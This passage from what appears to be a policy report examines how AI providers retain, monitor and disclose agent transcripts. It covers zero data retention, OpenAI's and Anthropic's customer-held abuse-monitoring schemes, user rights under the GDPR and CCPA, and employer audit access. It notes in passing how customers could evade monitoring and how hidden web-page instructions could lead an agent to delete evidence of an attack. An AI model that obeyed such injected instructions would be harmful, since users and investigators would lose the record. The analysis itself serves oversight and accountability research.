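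| Uploaded files | Not eligible; stored until deleted or expired | Not eligible; stored until deleted or expired |
| Code run on the provider's machines | Allowed; temporary files until the container expires | Not eligible; up to 30 days |
| Outside tools called through MCP | Allowed; the tool server's own policy applies | Not eligible; standard policy applies |

Anthropic excludes hosted sessions from zero data retention (ZDR), even when they use its self-hosted sandboxes. An orchestration platform can stay within ZDR by running the agent loop itself, but then it has to store the history, as Cursor does. For agents, ZDR usually means that another company stores the transcript.

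A programmer can also leave the ZDR arrangement without noticing. If a ZDR customer's software uses Anthropic's code execution tool, the request succeeds, and Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days. Anthropic regards this as the customer's choice to forgo ZDR for that data. For customers who handle health records under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, Anthropic's servers reject most requests that use a feature outside the HIPAA arrangement. Anthropic could presumably offer ZDR customers the same protection.

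On Amazon Bedrock, too, a copy of the data can remain after a developer tells the responses endpoint not to store anything. According to AWS, some models retain data for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve it. To guarantee zero retention, the customer has to set a separate retention mode to "none".

Even an eligible request can leave temporary traces. OpenAI may cache the intermediate numbers a model computes from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours. If a request runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes so the customer can collect it. Anthropic holds its prompt caches in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire. An investigator would rarely hear of a problem in time to use any of these traces.

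Other exceptions last much longer. OpenAI keeps suspected child-abuse images because American law requires it to report them. Anthropic can keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR, and it also keeps its classifiers' results. If classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless sessions, as assumed earlier, they would flag about 200 harmless sessions a month for a ZDR customer with 200,000 monthly sessions. If Anthropic kept them all for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 4,800 of that customer's harmless sessions.

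### OpenAI's other arrangements

Of the OpenAI arrangements that customers can easily confuse with zero data retention (ZDR), Modified Abuse Monitoring is the closest. Both keep customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs, but Modified Abuse Monitoring doesn't restrict application state, so customers can use stored conversations and hosted agents as normal. ZDR also makes the chat completions and responses endpoints treat every request as a request not to store data, even if a programmer has asked for storage.

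When OpenAI withdraws a customer's exemption from the abuse monitoring logs for a particular model, it applies either Private Retention or Safety Retention instead.

| Arrangement | Text kept to detect misuse | Where | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Approved reviewers |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | Nowhere | Nobody |
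| ZDR | None | Nowhere | Nobody |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled requests | The customer's storage | Nobody, unless the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled requests | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Flagged requests | OpenAI | Reviewers |

The exception for suspected child-abuse images applies on top of these rules.

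Customers using Private Retention have reason to ask who holds the encryption keys. In its August announcement, OpenAI described storing records on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI's employees can't copy. But its documentation for Private Retention rules out human review "unless required by applicable law", which suggests that in some configurations someone at OpenAI could open the records.

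### The dispute over 30 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and required 30 days of retention on every platform that offered them. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already retained their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to give it up or stay with older models.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that with every earlier model, Amazon Bedrock customers' prompts had stayed inside AWS, out of the model developer's reach. To use the new models, customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this removed the main reason for buying a model through AWS. One commenter held health data and had a contract with AWS, as American law requires, but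 none with Anthropic. A practitioner in Germany called the requirement a deal breaker.

Farris also criticised AWS for activating the setting at the same moment as the models, without warning security teams, and for logging changes to the setting under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity. A company's existing alarms for Bedrock would therefore have missed an employee who opted in. On 12 June, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users because of an American export-control directive unrelated to retention. The models later returned.

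AWS's later terms address Farris's main objection. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the retained text for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 itself, doesn't share it with Anthropic, and carries out any human review of flagged traffic.

The GDPR doesn't forbid a supplier to store data for 30 days, but as InfoQ points out, a regulated company would have had to amend its contracts, update its list of suppliers that handle personal data, and review its legal basis for each use of the models. Anthropic later acknowledged that some customers would also have had to notify all of their own customers. Willing overstates the legal problem in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

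In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. The following week, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to detect such attacks without giving up zero data retention. OpenAI began rolling it out on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective.

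On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the public beta began in late November.

The 30-day retention rule is still the default for Anthropic's Covered Models, which now number six. A company can limit the rule to one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep zero data retention (ZDR) in the others. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that turning retention on affects only new requests, and that a company can't turn it off again in a workspace with customer-managed keys.

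Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications until they move to EFS. On Bedrock, AWS plans to end this arrangement on 31 December 2026 and then retain all traffic for up to 30 days. The purchasing agent's platform sells its service to other companies, so it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to offer the manufacturer the same terms.

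This temporary exemption weakens Anthropic's claim that retention was essential, because some customers used Anthropic's strongest models for months without retention. The added risk may have been small, since Anthropic chose the customers and its classifiers still checked each request. But if the risk was small in September, Anthropic could probably have exempted the same customers in June.

Google's role in this was mainly to host Claude. It offers EFS for the Claude models on its cloud, and Pogorelec reports that Google runs the safeguards itself where it manages the models.

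### How the two systems work

Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide for Private Safety Processing. Together with OpenAI's own description, the summary gives this sequence for a ZDR customer:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own account at Amazon or Microsoft.
2. OpenAI's classifiers check each request. If they flag one, or if a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the customer's storage.
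3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and can share the text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

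EFS stores more, because the customer's account receives inputs and outputs in general. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and, when they detect a possible threat, create a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team collects the alert from storage or through an API, and can then look up the prompts and responses in its own account. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer to the customer's storage.

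| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the customer's storage | Flagged and sampled requests | All requests in the monitoring window |
| Period | 30 days | A rolling window; the usual rule for these models is 30 days |
| Encryption keys | The customer's, if it chooses | The customer's, if it chooses |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic, or AWS or Google where they run the model |
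| Alert | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Safety Case to the customer |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |

What each system stores affects what it can find. Suppose a campaign consists of 60 requests that each look harmless alone. If OpenAI sampled 5% of requests, the customer's storage would contain three of them on average, which might not be enough to reveal a pattern. EFS would store all 60, but a thief who broke into the storage could also read far more.

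CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research on how Anthropic and OpenAI differed in August. In Gogia's view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

Both systems protect stored text, but the model still has to process each prompt to answer it. Cognition, a coding company quoted in Anthropic's announcement, expects that customer data will "never leave our side" under EFS, but that can't be literally true if another company runs the model.

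### What customer-managed keys do

A customer-managed key is a master key that stays in a key service the customer controls. The provider's software encrypts records with a temporary data key, has the customer's key service encrypt that data key with the master key, and stores the encrypted data key with the records. To read a record later, the software must send the key service a request to decrypt the data key, and the key service can log or deny the request.

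OpenAI says that customers who use its encryption-key feature give it permission to call the key service, and that it never needs to see how the master key works. OpenAI changes the data key every 24 hours for encryption and every hour for decryption. If one data key protects many records, the customer's log will show that OpenAI's software unlocked the key, but probably not which records it then opened.

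The provider's monitoring software has to decrypt the text, so these keys can't prevent it from reading the text. Their main benefit is letting the customer cut off access later without asking the provider to delete anything. If the manufacturer in the bearings case withdrew its permission, the provider could no longer read the manufacturer's stored records, perhaps after a short delay while an already unlocked key remained in use. Until then, the provider's internal controls determine whether a person as well as a program could use the permission.

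### When the customer is the suspect

Sending alerts to the customer works well when a bank's key is stolen, because the bank knows which programs should be using that key at any given hour. The bank can also investigate an employee who misuses an agent, as long as the alerts don't go to that employee.

If the company itself is the wrongdoer, the alert tips it off. The company can use its own logs to work out which requests triggered the alert, then change its methods. A quiet investigation by the provider would avoid this. Requiring approval reduces the risk, because criminals with throwaway accounts are unlikely to qualify. But a company that misuses agents can look respectable on an application form, as the French advertising agency behind the fake news sites might have.

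OpenAI can still suspend such a customer's account based on the category and severity. But its employees would have to decide without seeing the text, and a dishonest customer that appealed could choose which text to show them. Anthropic's announcement mentions only flags that go to the customer. However, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check each request, and it keeps their results for ZDR customers, so it would have some information to act on even if EFS sent it nothing.

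A dishonest customer can also destroy the records. OpenAI forbids storage rules that delete them within 30 days, but the customer owns the storage account and may control the key. If the customer deleted a record early, OpenAI could see from its index that the record was missing and would have reason to ask questions or suspend the customer's account, but nobody could recover the text from the index. A write-once setting, which stops even the storage account's owner from deleting a file before a set date, would protect the file but not the key. Stronger protection would require an independent custodian to hold both the file and the key.

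A customer that ignores its alerts is probably a more common problem. On the assumptions used earlier for classifiers, a customer with 200,000 sessions a month would get about 200 false flags and two true ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 17 hours a month. A bank can manage that, but the pump manufacturer might give the job to one IT employee, who could stop paying attention after a few months of false alarms. Looking for patterns across sessions should reduce false alarms, as it does for the provider's own reviewers.

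If AWS's abuse checks on Bedrock detect a possible violation, AWS may email the customer for information and may suspend a customer that doesn't respond. OpenAI and Anthropic could similarly require customers to acknowledge a serious alert within, say, three days, and restrict the accounts of those that don't. The provider would need to know only how severe the alert was and whether someone had answered it, so it wouldn't have to read any text.

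An attack that uses keys stolen from several customers is hard to spot, because each customer sees only its own alerts. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention misuse spread across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether the software compares different customers' records. If it doesn't, twenty companies could each dismiss one odd alert from the same attack. OpenAI might notice twenty alerts in the same category in one week, but its employees couldn't compare the prompts behind them.

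### What an injured outsider can get

Neither system would help the unpaid bearings supplier much. Under ordinary ZDR, the model provider has no text to give the supplier unless a classifier flagged the run, which is unlikely for a routine purchase. Under Private Safety Processing, the run would probably reach the manufacturer's storage only through sampling. Suppose OpenAI samples 1% of requests at random. Because the platform resends the history with each request, each of the last 11 requests (steps 190 to 200) would contain both the directory's reply and the model's choice of payee. The chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^11, or about 10%. Even a sampled record would expire on day 30, before the supplier complains on day 45.

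Under EFS, the record of the whole run would be in the manufacturer's storage, at least for the monitoring window. The Stack notes that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so the manufacturer could keep it for longer. But the supplier would have to ask the manufacturer for the record or go to court, and the manufacturer has an obvious stake in a record that proves its own agent's mistake.

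ZDR is only partly to blame for this. Under OpenAI's default retention, the supplier would have had no simple way to request the log on day 20, and the log would have expired by day 45. But ZDR removes the chance that a company with little stake in the dispute still has a copy. That copy would matter most if the manufacturer and the supplier disagreed about what the model had produced.

Gogia describes Private Safety Processing as a tool for detecting abuse that was never meant to give companies a forensic record. He argues that ZDR has shifted the burden of keeping evidence to OpenAI's customers rather than removing it.

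### What anyone can verify

EFS and Private Safety Processing both let customers check more than an ordinary promise of deletion. A customer that holds the storage can log every read, and one that also holds the keys can log every request to use them. But the customer can't tell whether the provider made another copy while the model was answering. The supplier and members of the public can't check either of these. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and verification is the hard part.

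With remote attestation, the provider could run its monitoring program on protected hardware whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The hardware would sign a statement identifying the exact program, and the customer's key service would unlock the data key only for a program that the customer or its auditor had examined. If that program had no way to save the text or show it to a person, the customer would no longer have to rely on the provider's word.

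In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an outline of a talk, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. The outline lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because an auditor has to examine every new version of the program. If a provider changed its detection software each week to keep up with attackers, the auditor would have to review it each week, or customers would have to trust the provider again. The model would also have to run on protected hardware, since otherwise someone could copy the prompts there. Even perfect attestation wouldn't establish that the program is good at finding misuse.

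### The deployer's own log

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits only what the model provider keeps, so the manufacturer can still keep a complete log of its own. Anthropic's OpenTelemetry export still works under ZDR for eligible features. Several of Anthropic's tools, including those for shell commands, screenshots and memory, store their data in the customer's environment anyway. The manufacturer's log could include approvals and details of its own systems that the model provider never sees. It could keep this log for a year instead of 30 days.

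For most purposes, a log the deployer holds is better than one the provider holds. The manufacturer's engineers could find out why the agent paid the wrong company, and a regulator could demand the log from the organisation responsible for the agent. A company with strict confidentiality duties could investigate errors and answer regulators without exposing its clients' affairs to a provider's reviewers. Privacy from the provider is therefore compatible with accountability, as long as the deployer keeps the log and is willing to hand it over.

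The arrangement fails if the deployer alters the log. For example, the manufacturer could delete the correct supplier from the stored directory reply, making the directory appear to have caused the error. The model provider received that reply in many requests, but under zero data retention (ZDR) it has no copy to compare with the log.

A provider could make a customer's transcripts checkable without keeping any text by storing a hash of each request and response with the time. An altered transcript would no longer match its hashes, and a hash with no matching entry in the customer's log would reveal a missing request. Very short or predictable messages would need an added random value so that nobody could identify them by hashing likely guesses. Anthropic already allows something similar under zero data retention (ZDR), where one of its caching features briefly retains hashes and token counts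 to compare one request with the next, but a record meant for disputes would have to last for years.

Hashes don't help if the deployer never kept a log. Where the AI Act doesn't require a log, providers could require one themselves. OpenAI already makes ZDR conditional on additional terms, and it could add a term requiring customers that run agents to keep their own transcripts for a minimum period.

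## Users' rights to see, export and delete their agent histories

Privacy law lets people ask for the records of their own agent use, regardless of what the companies holding them have agreed among themselves. The GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) give people rights to see, export and delete their personal data. These rights work reasonably well for a conversation with one company but less well for an agent's run, because the export may lack the screenshots and browsing steps, and other companies hold copies of the rest of the record.

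Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to book flights for herself and a friend. The agent compares fares on several websites, signs in to an airline's site, enters both passport numbers and the friend's request for a wheelchair, and asks the woman to confirm the payment. A month later she wants to know exactly what it did.

### Seeing the record

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. As *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains, they can also ask why the company processes the data, who receives it and how long the company plans to keep it. The company has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complicated. The CCPA gives a business 45 days, which it can extend once by another 45. The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as one for annual revenue.

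*Data Portability Revisited* also claims that the right of access doesn't cover data a company has observed or derived. That seems wrong, because Article 15 covers any personal data about the person, and the CCPA expressly includes inferences used to build a profile of someone. This matters for agents because software writes most of what they store about a user.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the memories ChatGPT keeps about its users, using data that 80 regular users had requested under the GDPR and donated. The files of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. A keyword search found that only 84 of these, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. About half of the entries contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failing at a career change. Dash and colleagues classify 28% as personal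 data, but the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so all entries linked to an account probably qualify.

Users can review saved memories in ChatGPT's settings, but a memory page may not show everything the service can recall. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) gave five consumer services 83 personal details and compared what each could later reveal with what it displayed as stored memory. Without any cue to remember, ChatGPT displayed 39.8% of the details, Replika 38.6% and Claude 25.3%. Gemini and Copilot displayed none. ChatGPT could reveal a further 31% of the details that it didn't display, Gemini 30%, and Claude none. Some of this difference may come from old conversations, which the service can search and the user can read in her history.

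There is little evidence on whether AI companies answer access requests completely. Dash and colleagues studied memory and didn't test the files for gaps. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compares the responses of seven large online services, including Google and Microsoft, with their privacy policies, but it covers account data rather than agent runs.

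Companies in general have a poor record of answering data access requests from the privacy group noyb. According to its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), only 16.5% of its requests over eight years received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and the rest received none. CADE's *NOYB analysis finds most data access requests under GDPR not properly handled* gives the sample as 121 cases, so about 20 replies were satisfactory. Because noyb brings complaints against companies, its cases probably include a higher share of bad responses than a random sample would.

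OpenAI's own figures look much better. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 access requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company denied 534, and gives an average response time of less than 72 hours. But OpenAI groups together requests completed "in whole or in part", so a file without the agent's screenshots would count as completed, though noyb would probably call it incomplete.

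### Exporting it

Article 20 of the GDPR gives a narrower right than Article 15. It covers only data the person provided, and only if the company processes them automatically on the basis of her consent or a contract. She can get these data in a structured, machine-readable format and have the company send them directly to another service where technically feasible. The company's inference that she fears failure would fall under Article 15 but probably not Article 20. The CCPA combines the two rights by requiring a business to supply the copy in a form an average consumer can easily understand and, where feasible, in a machine-readable format she can take elsewhere.

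OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says users can request a copy of their data through a privacy portal or ChatGPT's settings. An export can take up to seven days, and the download link for a settings export expires after 24 hours. The conversations come as JSON, a text format designed for programs. *Data Portability Revisited* considers JSON of limited practical value to ordinary consumers, but OpenAI now includes a viewer that lets users search their conversations in a browser without uploading them. Business and Enterprise users have to ask their workspace owner instead.

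For the flight booking, the export would contain some parts of the record and possibly not others:

| Part of the run | Does a ChatGPT export include it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Yes |
| Tool calls | At least some; Dash and colleagues found tool messages among the conversations |
| Inferred memories | Yes in their files, as tool messages inside the conversations |
| Approvals | Probably, if the user confirmed in the chat, but OpenAI doesn't list them |
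| Screenshots | OpenAI doesn't specify |
| Browsing steps | OpenAI doesn't specify |

To find the memories, Dash and colleagues searched for the message with which ChatGPT's memory tool confirms an update, then followed its link back to the message that had triggered it. Their files predate OpenAI's current browsing agent, so they can't settle the last two rows. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports finding no specific memory field in the researchers' own data exports from Claude and Gemini.

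OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, now retired, kept screenshots and browsing history with the conversation until the user deleted it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide to the replacement, doesn't give a separate retention period for screenshots. If the woman's export contains no screenshots, she can still ask for them under Article 15, because a screenshot of the airline's form would show her name and passport number.

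An export is also only partly portable. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* recommends that users who change accounts upload the exported JSON file to the new account. A model can then read the old conversations, but the file doesn't carry over the signed-in browser sessions. A competing agent could also read the text, but it probably couldn't resume a half-finished task without a common format for tool calls and approvals.

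### Deleting it

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person have their data erased if, for example, the company no longer needs it or they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. The company can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. The CCPA's right to deletion also has exceptions for security and legal duties, and it covers only information the business collected from the consumer. That would include a passport number a user typed in, but not clearly a conclusion the software drew about them.

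Deleting the flight booking from ChatGPT takes several steps, because the data are in several places:

1. She deletes the chat. It disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. This also removes data from connected apps that the chat had retained, though disconnecting an app does not, as OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* explains.
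2. She deletes the itinerary if ChatGPT saved it to her file library, since saved files survive the deletion of a chat.
3. She checks her saved memories for anything about the trip or her friend.
4. She clears the cloud browser's data for the airline's site, which also ends the agent's signed-in session there.
5. She asks the airline and any other website to delete their own copies.

OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer for security or legal reasons, including when its classifiers have flagged the chat. It doesn't promise to delete chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. For its retired browsing agent, OpenAI allowed itself up to 90 days to delete chats and screenshots.

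Google users effectively have to choose between opting out of wider reuse of their chats and keeping a continuous chat history, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?* explains that deleting a chat on the company's workplace plans removes it from view, but separate retention rules apply to the company's back-end copy.

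A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history or create memories, though it can use existing ones if she leaves personalisation on, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. During that time, OpenAI may have a record that the user can't see in her history, which is bad for someone who might later need to dispute what happened.

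*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes letting users download or delete their data through commands in the chat. An agent could then clear the chat, files, memories and browser data in one operation. But hidden instructions on a web page might cause the agent to delete the evidence of an attack, so the service should require the user to confirm the deletion outside the chat and allow a few days to reverse it.

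### Other people and other companies

The woman's export contains her friend's passport number and a request that reveals something about the friend's health. Under the GDPR, giving one person a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights of others. OpenAI does little harm by returning details that the woman entered herself. It would be harder to decide what to do with details the agent found in someone else's email.

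The friend has rights of her own, though she never used the agent. If she asked OpenAI for her data, OpenAI would have to search another person's private chats for her name, and it might reasonably reply that it couldn't identify her. She could help by giving the date and the woman's account name. OpenAI should then disclose only the passages about her. If she also wanted them erased, OpenAI could remove the passport number and the wheelchair request but keep the record that the agent bought two seats, which the woman may need in a dispute with the airline.

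Few agent developers publish a procedure for users to see, export or delete their agent histories. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly showed a way to challenge an action.

When several companies hold a user's history, the user first has to find out which ones. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recorded the web traffic of 42 chatbot platforms during ordinary use to check whether they passed on details of conversations. Traffic recorded on the user's side doesn't include calls from OpenAI's servers to a tool server, so the woman has to rely on Article 15. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a company must normally name the actual recipients if a person asks. She can then write to each recipient, but each has its own month to answer. If OpenAI takes four weeks to name a fare-comparison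 service that keeps its logs for 30 days, those logs will probably be gone before the service replies.

Article 19 of the GDPR partly solves the problem of leftover copies. A company that erases data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CCPA makes a business pass deletion requests to its service providers. Recipients that are controllers can still refuse to erase the data if they have grounds to keep it. The airline can justify keeping the ticket for its accounts and passenger claims, but the fare-comparison service would find it harder to justify keeping the search under her name.

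If the woman instead books through a travel agency whose agent runs on OpenAI's API, she has to make her request to the agency, because OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* doesn't apply to content it processes for business customers. The agency must get the transcript from its orchestration platform if it doesn't have a copy. OpenAI may still have its abuse monitoring log, but it would associate the account with the agency and might not be able to identify her booking.

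### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also stop a company from deleting users' records. In their copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other news organisations wanted the company to preserve ChatGPT's output as possible evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of it, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world provided for it.

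On 13 May 2025 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion. She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve them without an order. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) reports that within days the court denied OpenAI's motion to reconsider.

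The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or endpoints with zero data retention. At a hearing on 27 May, the court confirmed that Enterprise was excluded.

The two sides then agreed to end the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to web domains the plaintiffs had named, wherever those users were.

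OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. The data starts before the order, probably because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still awaiting permanent deletion on 13 May. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs.

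If the purchasing agent had paid the wrong bearings supplier in June 2025, and its platform had used OpenAI without zero data retention, OpenAI would have kept its log of the run well past the usual 30 days. This wouldn't have helped the supplier much, because OpenAI allowed the preserved data to be used only to meet legal obligations, and the supplier would have had to make its own legal demand.

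The order to preserve deleted chats as evidence burdened a very large number of people who had no part in the lawsuit. A random sample of those chats would probably have been enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced newspaper articles, though not to find every instance. Wang's question in January suggested a narrower solution of this kind, and OpenAI might have avoided the broad order by offering one.

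### An explanation without a log

An applicant rejected by the pump manufacturer's hiring agent may care more about the reason than about a file of her data. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the "main elements of the decision taken". Mahale points out that neither requires explaining how the system produced its output.

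The manufacturer could explain the agent's role from its own procedures, for example that the agent ranked 300 applicants and a recruiter read the top 20. To explain why this applicant came 140th, the manufacturer would need the transcript, which it may not have kept because the duty to log doesn't begin until December 2027. Without a transcript, it could quote its general criteria or run the agent again. The second run might rank the applicant 90th for different reasons, and she couldn't tell that the explanation was a reconstruction.

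A standard might eventually specify what such logs should contain. Mahale finds that the European Commission's request for such a standard does not list any log contents and only refers back to Article 12. A draft standard was open for comment until August 2026.

Article 86 may also not have much legal effect yet. The amendment that delayed the logging duty also delayed the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Mahale treats the right as already in force. That reading fits the amendment better, because the legislators could have postponed Article 86 as well and didn't.

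The applicant can also use the GDPR, which entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of a decision made entirely by automated means. But Article 15 gives her access only to data the company still has. The GDPR's recitals discourage companies from keeping data solely to answer future requests, so the company may have no records to show her.

### A complete record on the user's own machine

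The complete user-held record that *Right to History* proposes would remove part of this dependence on companies. The paper comes with a working program, PunkGo, which sits between the agent and its log:

1. The agent submits an action, and PunkGo checks it against the agent's permissions and a budget that limits how much the agent can do.
2. If the action needs approval, PunkGo records the request and waits for a person to answer.
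3. PunkGo adds the permitted action to a log that the agent can't edit. It also updates a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which a change to any entry changes the hash at the top.
4. The agent gets a receipt with the entry's number and hash.

The user can export any part of the log with a proof that its entries belong to the log. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof for one entry is 448 bytes. Recording an action took a median of 1.3 milliseconds or less, too short to notice. The log also includes approvals, which OpenAI doesn't list among the contents of its exports.

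PunkGo doesn't log actions that it refuses, so the user couldn't see that an agent had repeatedly tried to open a forbidden folder. It records what the agent reports without checking whether those reports are true. When the agent runs a program, the log holds only hashes of the input and output, so the user has to store the text separately. In the flight example, the log could prove that the agent reported a payment at 14:07, but the user would still need the airline's or her bank's records to prove that the money arrived.

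Anyone with full control of the computer, including the user, can also rewrite the whole log. The airline would therefore have little reason to trust her copy unless she had regularly published the top hash or left it with someone else. PunkGo can export the hash in a suitable form, but doesn't arrange for anyone to hold it.

Keeping the record would burden most people, who would have to back it up, protect it from theft and know how to read it. Someone who lives with the user might also read it, which could be dangerous if that person is abusive. With PunkGo's current software, each new entry also takes longer to add than the last, so its developer abandoned a test with 100,000 entries. An agent performing 1,000 actions a day would reach that number in just over three months. Better programming can fix the slowdown. Sensible defaults could reduce the other burdens, but they probably wouldn't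 help someone whose laptop fails without a backup.

The friend has more reason to object, because a permanent log would keep her details on a machine she doesn't control. *Right to History* relies on the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity, under which the woman doesn't have a data controller's duties at home and the friend has no right under Article 17 to make the woman delete anything. If the woman were a travel agent booking for clients, the exemption wouldn't apply, and the log would need some way to erase data.

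The paper suggests encrypting each entity's entries with a separate key and destroying that key to erase them, but PunkGo doesn't do this yet. This method would also be hard to apply to an email thread that names five people, since destroying one person's key might make the thread unreadable for the other four.

A narrower right, with separate retention periods like the manufacturer's, would be easier to defend. The user's machine could keep the actions, approvals and times for years, and delete the messages, screenshots and passport numbers after a few months unless the user is in a dispute.

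## What employers and administrators can see

An employer that provides managed AI accounts can usually read what its employees typed, what the agent replied and much of what the agent did, in some cases even after an employee has deleted the conversation. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business customers this access. They differ mainly in who at the employer gets it and whether employees can erase anything.

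### From the audit log to the text

An investigation often starts with an audit log, which lists events but not the text of messages. When an employee uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot, Microsoft records who used it, when and in which program, along with the names of the files Copilot opened and an ID for each message. Microsoft stores the text of the messages in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Neither the employee nor an administrator can open that folder directly, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which lawyers use to find and export documents for a dispute.

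Google has a similar search tool called Vault. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a compliance interface that lets the employer's own software download the records. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the company's interface returns chats as well as transcripts from Claude Code, the Chrome extension and Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic captures these sessions when the requests reach its servers, so the employer doesn't have to install anything on the employee's laptop.

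| Product | What the employer can read | How far back | Who controls access to the text | What the employee learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts and replies; audit entries with file names | Text: as long as the employer's policy keeps it. Audit entries: 180 days by default | Compliance staff with the right role | The chats she sees in Copilot don't reliably show what her employer has kept |
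| ChatGPT Enterprise | Prompts and replies; traces of shared agents' runs | Compliance logs: 30 days, or longer if the employer downloads them | A workspace owner | A notice at account set-up lists the administrator's powers |
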